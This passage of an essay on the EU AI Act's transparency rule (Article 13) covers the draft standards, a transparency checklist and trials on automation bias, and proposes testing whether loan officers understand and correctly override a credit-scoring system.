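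Transparency is covered in a set of draft standards called the AI trustworthiness framework, which the standards bodies have reorganised more than once. In an older list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed each subject in its own part.

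| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out for public comment on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026, with no sign of a public comment period since |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Open for public comment until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | How to assess conformity | Under development in July 2026 |

The date for logging comes from iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*, which gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the same step. The date for human oversight comes from *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page by DIN, the German standards body. For transparency, StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* gives only the scope: terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It is unclear from the scope whether those requirements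 will include evidence from users.

The split may have helped the easier subjects move ahead, since it is simpler to specify that a system must keep logs than that people must understand it. But the split also separates two subjects that depend on each other, because an overseer who misreads a score can't sensibly decide whether to override it. If the drafts are developed separately, an assessor could approve the documents under one and the override button under the other without anyone checking that the loan officer knows when to press the button.

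The first version may also contain known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure in which the organisations skip the formal vote if the public comment round ends in approval, and deal with the comments in the next version. If a bank commented that the draft ignores how loan officers actually read scores, the organisations might still publish the text unchanged. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

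Outsiders have limited ways to follow this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft standard on human oversight. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission's pending guidelines on the high-risk requirements could fill the gap, though they would not create a presumption of compliance. In its list of planned work, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission said it would issue them during 2026, but it appears not to have done so by early December. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the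 draft came out on 19 May, after the Commission had missed a February deadline.

Providers of Annex III systems have less than a year until Article 13 applies. If the transparency standard isn't ready by then, they will still assess themselves, but without an agreed standard to assess against. They can use the terms in two international documents published in 2025, ISO/IEC 12792 on types of transparency and ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

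### A checklist for Article 13

Buscemi and colleagues, researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, propose a method that assessors could use now. They divide the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and match these with 66 checks. Each check is either a *control*, which confirms that a document, process or safeguard exists, or a *test*, which examines how the system behaves. They link eight of the checks to transparency. The table applies these eight checks to the bank.

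| Check | Type | What the assessor still doesn't know after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The system explains single outputs by a recognised method, such as feature attribution | Test | Whether the explanation is true, and what loan officers take it to mean |
| Saliency maps highlight the relevant parts of the input | Test | Anything about a credit score, since the method is mainly for images |
| A model card exists and is up to date | Control | Whether anyone at the bank reads it |
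| A datasheet describes the data | Control | Whether the bank compares it with its own applicants |
| A notice tells users that they are dealing with AI | Control | Whether they can interpret the output |
| Disclaimers state limits and assumptions | Control | Whether officers recognise an applicant to whom a limit applies |
| The system communicates risks and uncertainties | Control | Whether officers decide differently as a result |
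| Plain language explains technical terms | Control | Whether officers understand the terms correctly |

Six of the eight items on the checklist establish that something exists. The other two are tests, and they mainly establish that the system has an explanation function. No item measures whether a reader has understood anything.

The check on plain language comes closest, but an assessor who never asks a reader has to judge the text by its appearance. The Flesch formula, a common measure of readability, shows how little that reveals:

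$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

"The score is the odds of default" has seven words and eight syllables, so it gets 103 on a readability scale where 90 or above counts as very easy. But it is false, because the score is a probability. A 17% probability corresponds to odds of about 0.2, or 20%.

For some systems the checklist is stricter than the law. The documented neural network described earlier might comply with Article 13, but it would fail the first check because it gives no reasons for its scores. A provider could pass that check, however, by attaching a SHAP chart that no loan officer can read.

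How the checks are classified also matters. Calibration appears under robustness, although the bank needs it to interpret a score. One human oversight check is whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. Buscemi and colleagues class this check as a control, so an assessor could approve it after seeing a job description and an override button.

They tried the list on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. For transparency, they report SHAP, symbolic rules that show the system's reasoning, documentation of the models and data, and a future notice when the system is active. They don't report how often engineers understood an alert correctly. The project seems to have some of the data needed to find out, because engineers can override the system's decisions during development and the system logs those overrides. Someone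 could count how often the engineers overrode false alarms and how often they overrode alerts about real attacks.

The checklist is still useful because its controls find real faults, such as a missing datasheet, with little effort. Buscemi and colleagues describe their list as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive and invite others to extend it. A ninth check could test the finished product by giving it to the people who will use it.

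### What happened when researchers tested users

User trials give good reason not to rely on the presence of an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, across a series of experiments. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

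People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output, so in one sense they understood it. But they didn't follow its good predictions more closely, and seeing the formula made them worse at noticing large mistakes. For example, when the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw only the prediction corrected for the error better. The researchers suspected that the extra figures had overloaded those who saw the formula. An assessor working from a file would have rated the product with the visible formula as more transparent.

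The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so a provider might expect professionals to do better. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They showed the clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician judged some cases alone, some with a sound model and some with a deliberately biased one, which might rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, for example. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

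| Help from the model | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% achieved without help |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 points |
| Sound predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps could hint at the bias by highlighting areas irrelevant to the disease, but they reduced the damage by only about 2 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The clinicians therefore did not reliably use the heat maps to reject bad advice, although the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The heat maps are saliency maps, so the biased model would have met that item on the checklist.

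A study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is closer to the bank's situation. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or one that discriminated by gender. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, professionals described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study mainly concerns how people use recommendations rather than how well they understand an explanation, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a competent person overseeing a biased system will notice the bias.

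General training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult a language model's written advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors with sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice was written in ordinary sentences, but this did not protect the doctors from its errors. With only 22 doctors in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction matches the *JAMA* trial.

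Testing users is a better way to find out whether they understand a system's output than asking them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using SHAP and a readable additive model, and found that few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though many trusted them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice, for example by having them decide first. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A provider that chose its display by customer satisfaction could therefore choose a less safe one.

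Most of these trials tested one kind of explanation on one task, and heat maps are a crude way to explain a diagnosis, so the trials don't establish that explanations are useless. But they show that it is hard to predict from a display's content how it will affect decisions, which is the best argument for measuring that effect on each product.

### A test with the bank's loan officers

EU medicines law already requires companies to consult patients on the leaflet that goes into the box, and the Commission's 2009 guideline on readability describes how to test the leaflet on about 20 people. The tester asks each person questions that the leaflet should answer. The leaflet passes if 90% can find the information and 90% of those can show they understand it, which comes to 81%, or about 16 people in 20.

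The provider of the scoring system could put similar questions to loan officers who have read the instructions for use:

- Out of 100 applicants with this score, about how many will default?
- For which applicants are the scores less reliable?
- What should you do if an entry on the applicant's record is wrong?

This would be cheap, and it would catch the officer who misreads the weight of 0.8. But a panel of 20 is a rough measure. If only 70% of all loan officers would understand a passage, the chance that at least 16 out of 20 do so is:

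$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{20-k} \approx 0.24$$

So a passage that three officers in ten misunderstand would pass about one time in four.

Correct answers also don't guarantee good decisions. A loan officer may know that the scores are unreliable for newcomers and still accept such a score when tired or rushed. For a system with serious consequences, the provider could also test the decisions officers make. For example, it could recruit 80 officers from banks like its customers and give each of them 40 applications, based on past loans but with some problems added deliberately.

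| Applications | Number | What a good overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases with sound scores | 24 | Uses the score |
| A wrong entry that makes no difference to the decision | 4 | Corrects the record but keeps the result |
| A wrong entry that changes the decision | 4 | Sets the score aside |
| Applicants unlike anyone in the provider's tests | 4 | Looks for other evidence |
| A fault in the system, such as reading monthly income as annual income | 4 | Sets the score aside and reports the fault |

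Half the officers get the scores with only a one-line definition. The other half get everything the provider plans to supply, including the full instructions and any explanation function. The assessor compares how often each group sets aside the 12 scores it shouldn't rely on, and how often it wrongly sets aside the other 28. The assessor needs both figures because an officer who set aside every score would do perfectly on the first.

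Suppose the first group catches 40% of the bad scores and the second 60%. Each group has made 480 decisions on bad scores, but some officers are more alert than others, so 12 decisions by one person are less informative than one decision each by 12 people. If the correlation between one officer's decisions is 0.2, each group's results are worth only $480 / (1 + 11 \times 0.2) = 150$ independent decisions. The margin of error for the difference is then:

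$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{150} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{150}} \approx 0.11$$

The materials probably raise the share of bad scores that officers catch by 9 to 31 percentage points. An assessor who treated all 480 decisions as independent would report a margin of error of 6 points, which is too narrow.

Whether this counts as a success depends on how common bad scores are. Suppose the full materials also raise the share of sound scores that officers wrongly set aside, from 5% to 8%. In the test, each officer catches an average of 2.4 more bad scores and makes 0.8 more mistakes on sound ones. If 200 out of 10,000 scores are bad in real use, the bank's officers would catch 40 more bad scores but wrongly set aside 294 more sound ones. That may be acceptable if setting a score aside means a ten-minute check, but not if it means refusing a good borrower. The assessor therefore has to weight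 the results by how common bad scores are in real use and how serious each kind of mistake is, and should choose those weights before seeing the results.

A good result would not prove that the explanations are true, since even random highlighting helped people spot fake hotel reviews. Giving a third group of officers reasons taken from other applicants' scores would show how much of any gain came from the content of the explanations and how much from the extra attention they attracted.

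The provider could report the result in the instructions for use, as part of the human oversight measures under Article 13(3)(d). A bank that read "loan officers at mid-sized banks caught 60% of faulty scores in our test" would know it needed other safeguards for the remaining 40%. The unfinished transparency standard would be the natural place to set out the method and the pass mark.

### Objections to testing users

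The most obvious objection is cost. Testing 80 officers for four hours each at €60 an hour would cost €19,200, and preparing realistic cases might cost more. That is little for a company that sells scoring systems to dozens of banks, but a lot for a start-up selling a recruitment tool to joinery firms. The start-up could begin by questioning 20 office managers for perhaps an hour each. Providers also wouldn't have to repeat the whole test after an update that couldn't affect understanding, such as a move to a faster server, though they might after one that changes the display, the instructions or the meaning of the score.

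A provider could test the wrong users, for example by recruiting the most experienced officers from its best customer. Experience can make a large difference to the results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The inexperienced and the very experienced radiologists were each right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right in 20% of cases and the very experienced ones in 46%. A test on only the very experienced radiologists would have led a hospital staffed mainly by juniors to overestimate how well they would handle wrong suggestions. The provider should therefore sample from every group of customers it targets and report each group's results separately.

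A poor result could also be the fault of the officers or their bank, which is responsible for training them. Comparing the groups partly deals with this, because if officers with the full materials do no better than those with a one-line definition, the materials aren't helping, whatever the officers' ability.

A provider that knows the planted faults can coach participants to spot them, or mention those faults in the instructions. The remedy is to finalize the instructions before someone else chooses the cases, and to give participants only the training that customers get. But under Annex VI the provider assesses its own system, so nobody makes it bring in an outsider. It could keep the test plan and individual results in its technical documentation, where a market surveillance authority could examine them and repeat part of the test with officers the authority chooses. This would make coaching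 riskier, though still possible.

**Rare errors.** People search harder when they expect to find something. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In the test above, 30% of the scores are bad, so officers would probably catch a larger share of them than they do at work. Testing with a more realistic share of bad scores would require thousands of cases. It would take less work for the bank to slip an occasional prepared case into the officers' normal work and see how they handle it, as airport authorities do with images of weapons. The bank would have to make sure that no real applicant was affected, and officers might resent the practice.

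A test of decisions measures whether the bank's staff can use and oversee the system, but an applicant's right to an explanation doesn't depend on the staff's performance. If seeing reasons made officers slightly worse at catching errors, as the visible formula did for the apartment prices, the bank could remove the reasons from the screen, but it would still have to give them to any applicant entitled to them. Tests could also improve the letters that explain decisions to applicants. A tester could show applicants a refusal based on a wrongly recorded payment and count how many find the entry they should dispute. But an applicant's right to a true account of the decision doesn't depend on how likely they are to find the mistake.
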